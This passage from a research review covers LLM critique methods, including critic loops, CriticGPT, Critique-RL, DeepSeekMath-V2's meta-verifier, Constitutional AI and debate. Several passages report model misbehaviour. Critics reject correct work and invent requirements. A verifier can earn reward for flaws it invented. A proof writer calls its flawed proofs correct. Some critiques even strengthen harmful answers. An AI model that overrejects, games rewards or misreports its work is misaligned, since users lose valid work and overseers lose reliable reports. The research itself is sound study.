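The critic lowered the score for writing operations by 1.6 to 15.5 points. None of these four losses was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a larger test with 84 tasks found a significant loss of 7.0 points for Claude. The score is also a weak indicator of the cleaned table's quality. In the main comparison, 89.9% of the cells in Claude's tables were correct with a critic and 89.4% without.

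Transcripts from 50 tasks suggest why the lists got worse. The helper agreed with 95.3% of the most aggressive critic's objections, and 51.9% of the operations it added as a result addressed problems that did not exist in the table. Lists that were already good lost 6.3 points, while poor ones gained 3.2. In a small test on filling in missing values, the loop also broke 7 of 38 right answers and fixed only 1 of 12 wrong ones.

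All six versions of the critic's instructions lowered accuracy on missing values, and the checklist version lowered it most. With the checklist, the critic had to check whether the proposed value already appeared in the table. The correct value often doesn't, so the critic rejected 66.3% of valid answers.

The critic helped much more with finding errors. Claude's F1 rose by 27.4 points, with precision rising from 27.9% to 68.5% and recall from 17.2% to 44.1%. Gemini's F1 rose by 31.0 points, but mostly because its first answers were often in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Stricter formatting instructions reduced that gain to 1.4 points. Qwen3 gained 7.6 points and DeepSeek gained 7.4.

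A vote among five answers from Claude scored only 17.6, so sampling alone does not explain the improvement. But the vote used fewer than half as many tokens as the loop, and Claude might have gained as much by rechecking its own list. The loop's benefit shrank as tables grew, to 10.0 points on 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows.

The critic's effect may depend mainly on whether it can check each part of the answer against the table. Repairing faulty cells requires the helper to write new values, but the critic could compare each repair with the surrounding data, and it raised Claude's F1 on this task from 20.6 to 46.7. When Claude had to give a single overall description of a table, the critic lowered its accuracy from 92% to 77%.

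### The Meta study's benefit condition

Parmar and colleagues summarise these results in a condition for when a critic helps. Let *g* be the share of the helper's answers that are right, *c* the share of answers that the critic judges correctly, and *r* the chance that the helper finds the right answer once the critic has caught an error. The critic helps when

(1 − *g*)*cr* > *g*(1 − *c*).

This is the earlier break-even rule, with the fix rate and break rate expressed in terms of their causes. The fix rate is *cr* because the critic must detect the error and the helper must then correct it. The break rate is 1 − *c* because every mistaken objection turns a right answer into a wrong one.

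Suppose the helper is right 80% of the time. If catching an error is enough to correct it, as when the helper deletes a false alarm from a list, the critic must judge more than 80% of answers correctly for the loop to fix more answers than it breaks. If the helper finds the right replacement only one time in five, the critic must judge more than 95% correctly.

The condition assumes that the helper accepts good and bad objections equally often. Under that assumption, accepting objections more often makes the net gain or loss larger, but doesn't change whether the loop fixes more answers than it breaks. A helper that can tell good objections from bad ones does better than the condition predicts.

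Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicted the direction of the effect on all their task types, with no false positives in 19 published comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they graded the critic's accuracy as high or low from the nature of the task instead of measuring it, and several of the effects were close to zero. In one numerical test, they estimated the critic's accuracy from the loop's precision, which makes the prediction partly circular. The condition is a sensible way to think about a new task, but it has not yet passed a test with independently measured values.

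### A critic that runs code

In grounded critique, the critic backs its objections with an outside check. Parmar and colleagues let the critic write and run short Python programs on the data being cleaned, so it could count duplicate rows or look up a column before objecting. They also tested a stricter helper that acted only on objections citing specific evidence in the data. With the text-only critic, this rule cut the share of objections the helper accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%. The table shows Claude's results for writing cleaning operations.

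| Set-up | Valid columns | Difference from helper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Helper alone | 81.4% | |
| Helper checks its own work by running code | 80.1% | −1.3 |
| Separate critic without code | 74.3% | −7.0 |
| Separate critic runs code | 81.7% | +0.3 |
| Separate critic runs code, helper requires evidence | 86.7% | +5.3 |

Only the loss of 7.0 points and the gain of 5.3 were statistically significant. Parmar and colleagues present four of these set-ups, all except the fourth row, as a factorial test, which here means independently varying two features, a separate critic and the ability to run code. They conclude that a separate critic is essential because running code did not help the model that checked itself.

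The winning set-up differs from self-checking in having both a separate critic and a stricter helper that demands evidence. Without the stricter rule, the separate critic scored only 1.6 points more than the self-checking model. A self-checking model with the same demand for evidence would be a fairer comparison. The results do support combining a code-running critic with the stricter helper. Running code removed the damage done by the critic, and requiring evidence turned the result into a gain. With Qwen3, which accepted only about 60% of objections even without the stricter rule, the code-running critic scored 93.0% without that rule, compared with 90.7% for the helper alone.

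A critic that runs code can still raise a false objection. If a model writes both the program and the tests, a faulty test can reject a correct program and lead the helper to repair it needlessly. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two existing methods did this on many problems. It substantially reduced needless corrections by discarding tests derived from reference programs that it rated as unreliable. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may also receive an accurate error message and still blame the wrong part of the program. Many tasks have no outside check to run.

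### Weak critics and strong helpers

A critic doesn't always have to be as capable as the helper. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised. The small model only needs to suggest a useful direction for the revision, for example by noting that the answer ignores a condition. Jin and colleagues first tested these critiques without any training, then used such critiques to train the larger model.

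| Questions | Strong helper | Weak critic | Helper alone | After weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

On AIME, the critic solved only 40.0% of the problems by itself. The helper's improvement there was two problems out of 60, which could easily be chance. The gain on GPQA is also small.

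The large gain on IFEval may come more from the second attempt than from the criticism. Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had led the helper to spoil a correct answer, and counted how often at least one of 16 revised answers was right. This happened 88.0% of the time with these bad critiques, compared with 90.8% for ordinary critiques and 77.8% for 16 answers without revision. A baseline in which the strong model revised without a critique would have separated the two effects, but none was included.

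On GPQA, the content of the critique mattered more. The corresponding figures were 83.3% with bad critiques, 90.4% with ordinary ones and 83.8% without revision. The revised answers used more computation, since each took two calls to the strong model and one to the weak model. With eight calls to the strong model, four revised answers included a right one 77.3% of the time, while eight plain answers did so 81.3% of the time. With 16 calls, revision did better, at 86.4% compared with 83.8% for plain answers. Achieving any of these rates in practice would require something else to pick out the right answer.

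A weak model can do more harm when it supplies a complete solution. In Reitich's experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of a set of arithmetic problems alone, and a Mistral model solved 34.6%. When Llama was given the Mistral model's worked solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Jin and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the two results are not directly comparable. But both are consistent with the idea that a weak critic should point out a possible problem and leave the strong model to solve it.

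## How a model is trained to criticise

A developer can train a model to solve mathematics problems by comparing its final answers with an answer key. Critiques have no such key, because one faulty program can have many good critiques. A grader has to check every complaint in a critique and look for missed errors, which can take as much skill as reviewing the program from scratch.

It is easier to grade only the critic's verdict that an answer is right or wrong, but a critic can then catch nearly every error by rejecting nearly everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 228 pieces of chip design code to review, half of which contained a bug. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the faulty designs, but also 59% of the correct ones. Models that rejected correct designs often misapplied a rule of the design language or invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

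A correct verdict can also rest on a false reason. Mahmud audited the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. A reward based only on verdicts would count its rejections without a correct explanation as good critiques.

### Precision and recall

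Precision and recall also apply to the individual errors that a critic lists. Suppose a program has five bugs, and a cautious critic reports four problems, three of which are real. Its precision is 75%, and its recall is 60% because it found three of the five bugs. Another critic lists 25 problems, including all five bugs, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 20%. Training that only rewarded a critic for each bug found would favour the long list, while training that only penalised false reports would favour a critic that never reports anything.

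Precision also depends on how much of the work is faulty. In the table, each rejection in Mahmud's experiment counts as one reported error. The last column shows the precision if only one design in ten had a bug and the models' error rates stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Recall | Correct designs rejected | Precision, half faulty | Precision, one in ten faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 86% |
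| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 63% | 16% |

All four reviewers catch almost every bug, but in a project where one design in ten is faulty, about five out of six rejections by GPT-4.1 would be false alarms.

Developers can shift this balance through the reward. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a critic that received a reward of 0.8 for correctly rejecting a wrong solution to a math problem and 0.6 for correctly accepting a right one. Rejecting then has the higher expected reward when the solution has less than a 57% chance of being right, since at 57% the two expected rewards are about equal (0.8 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6 × 0.57). With equal rewards, the threshold would be 50%. Training with the unequal rewards made the critic stricter, so it accepted fewer of the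 right solutions, but a larger share of the solutions it accepted were right.

### Planted bugs and ranked critiques

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made up for the missing answer key by planting bugs whose location they knew. The training had four steps:

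1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as if they had found it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses other severe problems, or contains trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
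3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors who knew the bug found the critiques easier to grade and agreed more often about which was better. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without the planted bugs did much worse. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to testing. No labelled collection of reasoning errors exists, so it plants known errors in sound security analyses and measures whether a model acting as judge finds them.

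One critique by CriticGPT contains a useful objection and a poor one. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside the folder /safedir, and which checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly wrote that files in a similarly named folder, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check. It also wrote that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although read-only access is, if anything, safer.

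Critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that lets the developer choose the balance. The program repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage of code and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions, and ends up with 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *λ* × number of passages quoted.

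A larger *λ* gives longer critiques with higher recall and lower precision. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because to find out they would have to collect a separate set of ratings for each one.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. But the test resembled CriticGPT's training data, and before the search was added, the critic had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, which are a fairer test, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time.

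Planted bugs can also differ from natural ones in difficulty. Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program had inserted by changing a single operator. In McAleese and colleagues' study, by contrast, people had more trouble with the planted bugs. Contractors had deliberately made those bugs subtle, and a person had already caught each of the natural ones.

People who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than unaided people's. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with the critic outperform those without it 60% of the time. This figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, so 50% would mean no difference.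 It doesn't measure how many more bugs people found.

CriticGPT also found faults outside code. Contractors reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. In 24% of cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in only 6% of cases. The comparison overstates how much reading the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers in the first group.

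On difficult programming contest problems, an early version of the critic did not significantly help people choose the correct solution from a pair. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool a person, while the critic got only one attempt at each. The project's purpose was to improve ChatGPT, but they also did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better ChatGPT.

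### A verdict first, then useful advice

CriticGPT depended on contractors to plant bugs and rank critiques. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used math problems with an answer key. The key shows whether the helper's answer was right before and after the critique, though it doesn't directly measure the quality of the critique itself.

After the helper had learned to revise its answers according to critiques, Xi and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only the critic. Giving the critic a reward of 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong made it too cautious. Its critiques spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Another version gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive, presumably because spoiling a right answer reduced its reward by at most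 0.2. In each case, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the helper's original answer matches the key, and the helper doesn't revise anything. In the second, the reward is

*r*(revision) + *β* × *r*(verdict),

where *r*(revision) is 1 if the revised answer is right and *r*(verdict) is the reward from the first stage. With *β* = 0.2, a critique that leads to a right answer earns 1.0 if its verdict was wrong and 1.2 if its verdict was right. Both stages also penalise the critic for drifting too far from the model it started as. An appendix gives *β* as 0.9 instead, but also reports that the choice makes little difference.

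The table shows the results when Qwen2.5-7B was both helper and critic. The baseline critic learned only by imitating example critiques.

| Questions | Helper alone | With baseline critic | With Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, baseline | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 90.4% |
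| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 78.1% |

Critique-RL raised the helper's accuracy by an average of 9.0 points. Xi and colleagues report the best result reached during training, so the figures are probably a little high.

The reward for verdicts seems to matter more than the order of the stages. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage lowered this only to 47.6%, since the second stage still rewards correct verdicts. Stopping after the first stage gave 45.9%.

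One round of critique takes three model calls (answer, critique and revision), so a fair comparison gives a helper working alone three attempts. Xi and colleagues trained a 7B helper directly with reinforcement learning and chose its final answer by a vote among its attempts. It scored 52.4% on MATH with three attempts and 56.8% with twelve, compared with 58.4% for one round of critique. SCoRe, a method that trains a single model to correct itself, reached 56.5%, so much of the gain doesn't require a separate critic.

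The critic's judgement did not transfer well to harder questions. On TheoremQA, which covers university mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, a different 7B helper got only 21.6% of the answers right. The baseline critic's verdicts were correct 24.4% of the time, close to the 21.6% it would have scored by approving every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 51.1%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 78.4%. Even so, the helper's accuracy rose to 30.4%.

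### Checking the critic's reasons

Xi and colleagues base rewards on verdicts and final answers, so a critic can earn them even if its reasons are false. This is a serious weakness for mathematical proofs, where the critic has to judge the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier.

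The verifier lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs that a model had written for olympiad-style problems. If their score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier earns

1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof a 0 can invent a flaw and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore asked the mathematicians to grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported only by invented flaws could earn nothing.

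The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while it scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so part of it might come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When they also asked the model to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the reward a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.76 on the quality of the proof and 0.24 on the accuracy of the self-assessment. The table gives the reward in four cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives full marks to an accurate assessment.

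| Proof | Writer's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error is always better than hiding it, but the writer earns much more by repairing the proof before submitting it.

As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed newly labelled proofs to train on. To label each proof, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier on it many times. For every analysis that reported a flaw, they ran the meta-verifier several times and took the majority verdict. A proof got the lowest reported score if enough of the analyses that gave that score passed this check. It got a score of 1 if no reported flaw held up. Unclear cases were sent to the mathematicians or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, these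 automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The finished model reached gold-medal level on two olympiads. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's judgement.

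The model used a great deal of computation to reach these scores. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. In every later round, it took the 64 best proofs, chose eight critiques of each and wrote a new proof from each pairing of proof and critique, 512 in all. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not enter a version trained without the meta-verifier, so the scores don't show how much it helped to check the critic's reasons.

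### How large a critic must be

The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model both writes and checks proofs, so the critic and helper are the same size. A smaller critic would use less compute, but the evidence on whether it would work is mixed.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained one model to write reasoning that could have led to a given answer, and a critic to tell this reasoning from the genuine reasoning of another model. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the writer. Within a few hundred training steps, the critic found shortcuts for telling the two kinds of reasoning apart. It scored well on new examples but gave the writer nothing to learn from. Wang therefore made the critic at least as large as the writer. Wang mentions this only briefly, for one project, and gives no figures or systematic comparison of model sizes.

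In contrast, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found that small critics are enough for revising answers. They used one Qwen3 model to write an answer, another to criticise it and a third to revise it. They varied the size of one model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and kept the other two at 32 billion. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores, in points. The last column shows the average gain from a 0.6-billion-parameter critic over revision without critique.

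| Task | Varying the writer | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser | Gain from smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Speeding up code | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |

The size of the critic mattered least on every task, although for summaries it mattered almost as much as the size of the writer. In one meeting plan, the smallest critic flagged a meeting that lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75. The largest critic also flagged another meeting that began before the person was available. Larger critics catch more errors, as McAleese and colleagues found with bugs in code, but here the extra objections improved the revised answers only a little.

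Other experiments support using small critics. Xi and colleagues' 7B critic raised the accuracy of a 72B helper on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, a much smaller gain than with a helper of its own size. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched 95.3% of those from the much stronger GPT-5.4. Agreement can be high simply because most critiques deserve the same verdict, so this result is weaker evidence than an improvement in final answers.

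A larger critic can be less useful than a smaller one if the helper can't carry out its advice. In an example from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), an 8B helper revised a martial-arts story. A 32B critic proposed changes to the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, while an 8B critic asked for local changes. The larger critic's critique was rated higher, but the helper followed the smaller critic's advice far more closely (8.75 compared with 3.50). The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

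The critics in these experiments had different tasks. A small model can check a meeting plan against one stated condition at a time, and is useful even if it finds only some of the errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses a similarly narrow task, training a 4B critic to look only for incorrect references to the data in a table. Wang's critic had no particular error to look for, because it had to judge whether a whole piece of reasoning looked genuine.

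The studies also used the critic's output differently. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a strong reviser could ignore bad advice, and no model was trained on it. Wang's critic supplied the writer's training signal, so a critic that relied on shortcuts could make the training useless. Jin and colleagues trained a strong model with critiques from a weaker one, but kept only relevant critiques that led to a correct revised answer. The strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on following instructions. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% as training continued.

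## Constitutional oversight and critique against written principles

A model that critiques mathematical solutions can learn from an answer key or from mathematicians' grades. No answer key shows whether an answer is insulting or dangerous, so developers used to pay people to label which of two answers was less harmful, typically tens of thousands of times. With Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced these labels with a short list of written principles and a model that applies them.

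### The two stages of training

Bai and colleagues began with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it went along with many harmful requests. In the first stage, this model criticises and rewrites its own answers:

1. The model answers a request intended to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and tells the model to criticise its answer under that principle.
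3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. The program draws another principle and repeats the last two steps, for a total of four revisions.
5. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a fresh model, one without any training as an assistant, on the revisions. They add ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

In an invented example, a user wants a note that will make a flatmate feel stupid for eating the user's yoghurt, and the model's draft calls the flatmate a thief who grew up in a barn. The program draws a principle against insults. In response to a critique that the note humiliates someone who may have made an honest mistake, the model writes a new one about how taking food is a breach of trust. The next principle is against preachy language. After a critique that the new note lectures the flatmate, the model cuts it to "The yoghurt on the top shelf is mine. Please ask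 before you take one." The request and the revised notes go into the training data without the critiques, so the new model learns to write the better note straight away.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers each request twice, and a feedback model uses a randomly drawn principle to choose between the answers. One of the real principles favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For the yoghurt request, answer A might be the short note, and answer B a refusal to help embarrass anyone. Suppose the feedback model gives A an 80% probability of being the better answer. A separate preference model learns from many such comparisons to score single answers, and should score A above B by a margin that matches that probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

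Bai and colleagues got much worse results when they rounded the feedback model's probabilities to 0 or 1. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, it was nearly always almost certain of its choice, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduced this problem.

People still decided what counted as helpful. The preference model learned from 182,831 machine comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

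### What the original experiments measured

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better reply. The researchers used these choices to score the models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The workers rated the constitutional model as less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm, both overall and at a given level of helpfulness.

The comparison somewhat favours the constitutional model. Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The rival model was trained on human harm labels from an earlier period, when workers had tended to reward evasion, so it had probably learned the behaviour that the new instructions penalised.

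None of these scores measures factual accuracy. A separate test of 438 pairs of answers covered honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, but it measured how well models pick the better answer, not whether the trained assistant tells the truth.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to write a critique by comparing revisions that followed a critique with revisions that the model wrote directly. They scored both with a preference model trained on human labels. In small models, the critique made the revisions less harmful. In large ones it made no noticeable difference, although revisions with a critique always scored slightly higher. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions usually removed the harmful content. For a large model, then, most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting the answer under a clear instruction, and the critique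 adds little. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Harmlessness scores rose with each further revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Using more principles did not noticeably change harmlessness, though Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers.

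### Replications on small open models

The original results came mainly from a model with 52 billion parameters. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3 8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on a test of ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

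The trained model also sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced this to strings of emojis in the first-stage revisions, which the model had learned to imitate. Cleaning the data might fix the problem, so the repetition is weak evidence for Zhang's suggestion that self-improvement only emerges in larger models. The experiment doesn't show how much self-critique contributed to safety, because GPT-4o chose the better answers in the second stage and Zhang reports no scores for the model after the first stage alone.

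In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested self-critique without further training. They altered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that the models no longer refused harmful requests. Each model then answered 90 such requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models became much safer, and the one trained in reasoning produced no harmful answers in several categories after revision. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

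Qwen2.5 seemed better at recognising harm than its critiques suggested. After the alteration, it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether a described action was wrong, and its score on these questions fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, but it still scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. A model like this might do better in the second stage, where it only has to choose between two answers, than at writing critiques. But the alteration damaged Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 more than the Llama models, so the experiment can't show how the unaltered versions would compare.

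### Anthropic's constitution of 2026

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that it did so partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new document, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) describes the change as a move from a simple list towards teaching the model how to think. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that some firm rules remain, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

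Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and describes its role as more central than before. Claude produces much of the training material. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) lists four kinds: texts that help the model understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. The answers and rankings resemble what the two training stages used in 2022 produced.

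These statements describe how Anthropic trains its models, but they don't show how much the document changes Claude's behaviour. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated the document's effectiveness as an open question.

A written constitution can also guide a filter that runs while people use a model. The developer lists in the constitution the kinds of content to allow and block, has a model write examples of each, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then screens users' requests, the model's answers or both. The filter can stop a bad answer but doesn't explain the fault or repair it, so it replaces only the step of a critique system that decides whether an answer is acceptable.

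### Criteria written for one task

General principles are of little use for judging correctness, since telling a critic that answers should be accurate doesn't help it recognise an inaccurate one. A newer approach gives the judge a checklist, usually called a rubric, for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model work from reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then used the criteria to train Qwen2.5-7B.

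In one version, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. Suppose a question about a minor burn has one criterion of each kind: cool the burn under running water (essential), explain when to see a doctor (important), suggest a suitable covering (optional) and don't recommend butter (pitfall). An answer that meets every criterion except explaining when to see a doctor earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. An answer that recommends butter but meets the other three criteria earns 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69.

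Another version shows the judge the whole checklist and asks for a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. The table compares sources of reward on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that physicians wrote.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
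| Checklist written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A checklist written without a reference answer did barely better than showing the judge the reference. Combining the two produced the largest gain, which means that much of the knowledge about what is correct still comes from outside the judge.

HealthBench also grades answers with checklists, which may favour models trained on checklists. Gunjal and colleagues therefore tested their models on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The best checklist method beat the judge's overall rating there by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The GPQA Diamond result is better evidence that the method improves correctness. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than checklists written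 for each question.

Other researchers use checklists to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained grades its own answers against an average of 11 criteria. Self-grading cut the time per training step by up to 30%. *CriticGen* (2026) applies constitutional self-critique with a separate set of criteria for each question. One model uses those criteria to score an answer, explain its weaknesses, suggest a change and rewrite it.

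### Debate compared with constitutional critique

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) compares self-critique under written principles with debate. In the debate, three small models answer a harmful request, read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In the most successful form, GPT-4o-mini also asks them probing questions.

The system can also learn from its failures. After each debate, a classifier called LlamaGuard labels every answer as safe or unsafe. If any are unsafe, GPT-4o-mini writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The system later adds the five most relevant lessons to the debaters' prompts. These lessons work much like a constitution, except that the system writes them itself.

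Constitutional self-critique was a baseline in this experiment, separate from the debate. Each model worked alone, criticising and revising its own answers under principles written by people. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers across all rounds. Group A consisted of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and group B of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful content, while CoSafe contains longer conversations in which the harm is hidden.

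| Method | HarmBench, group A | HarmBench, group B | CoSafe, group A | CoSafe, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Revision without principles | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Constitutional self-critique | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Debate with a questioner and lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

On direct requests, revising under written principles worked much better than revising without them, and better than debate without lessons. In the longer conversations, self-critique did slightly worse than a single answer, while debate helped. The principles may have been poorly suited to harm that depends on the earlier conversation, but the experiment didn't test this.

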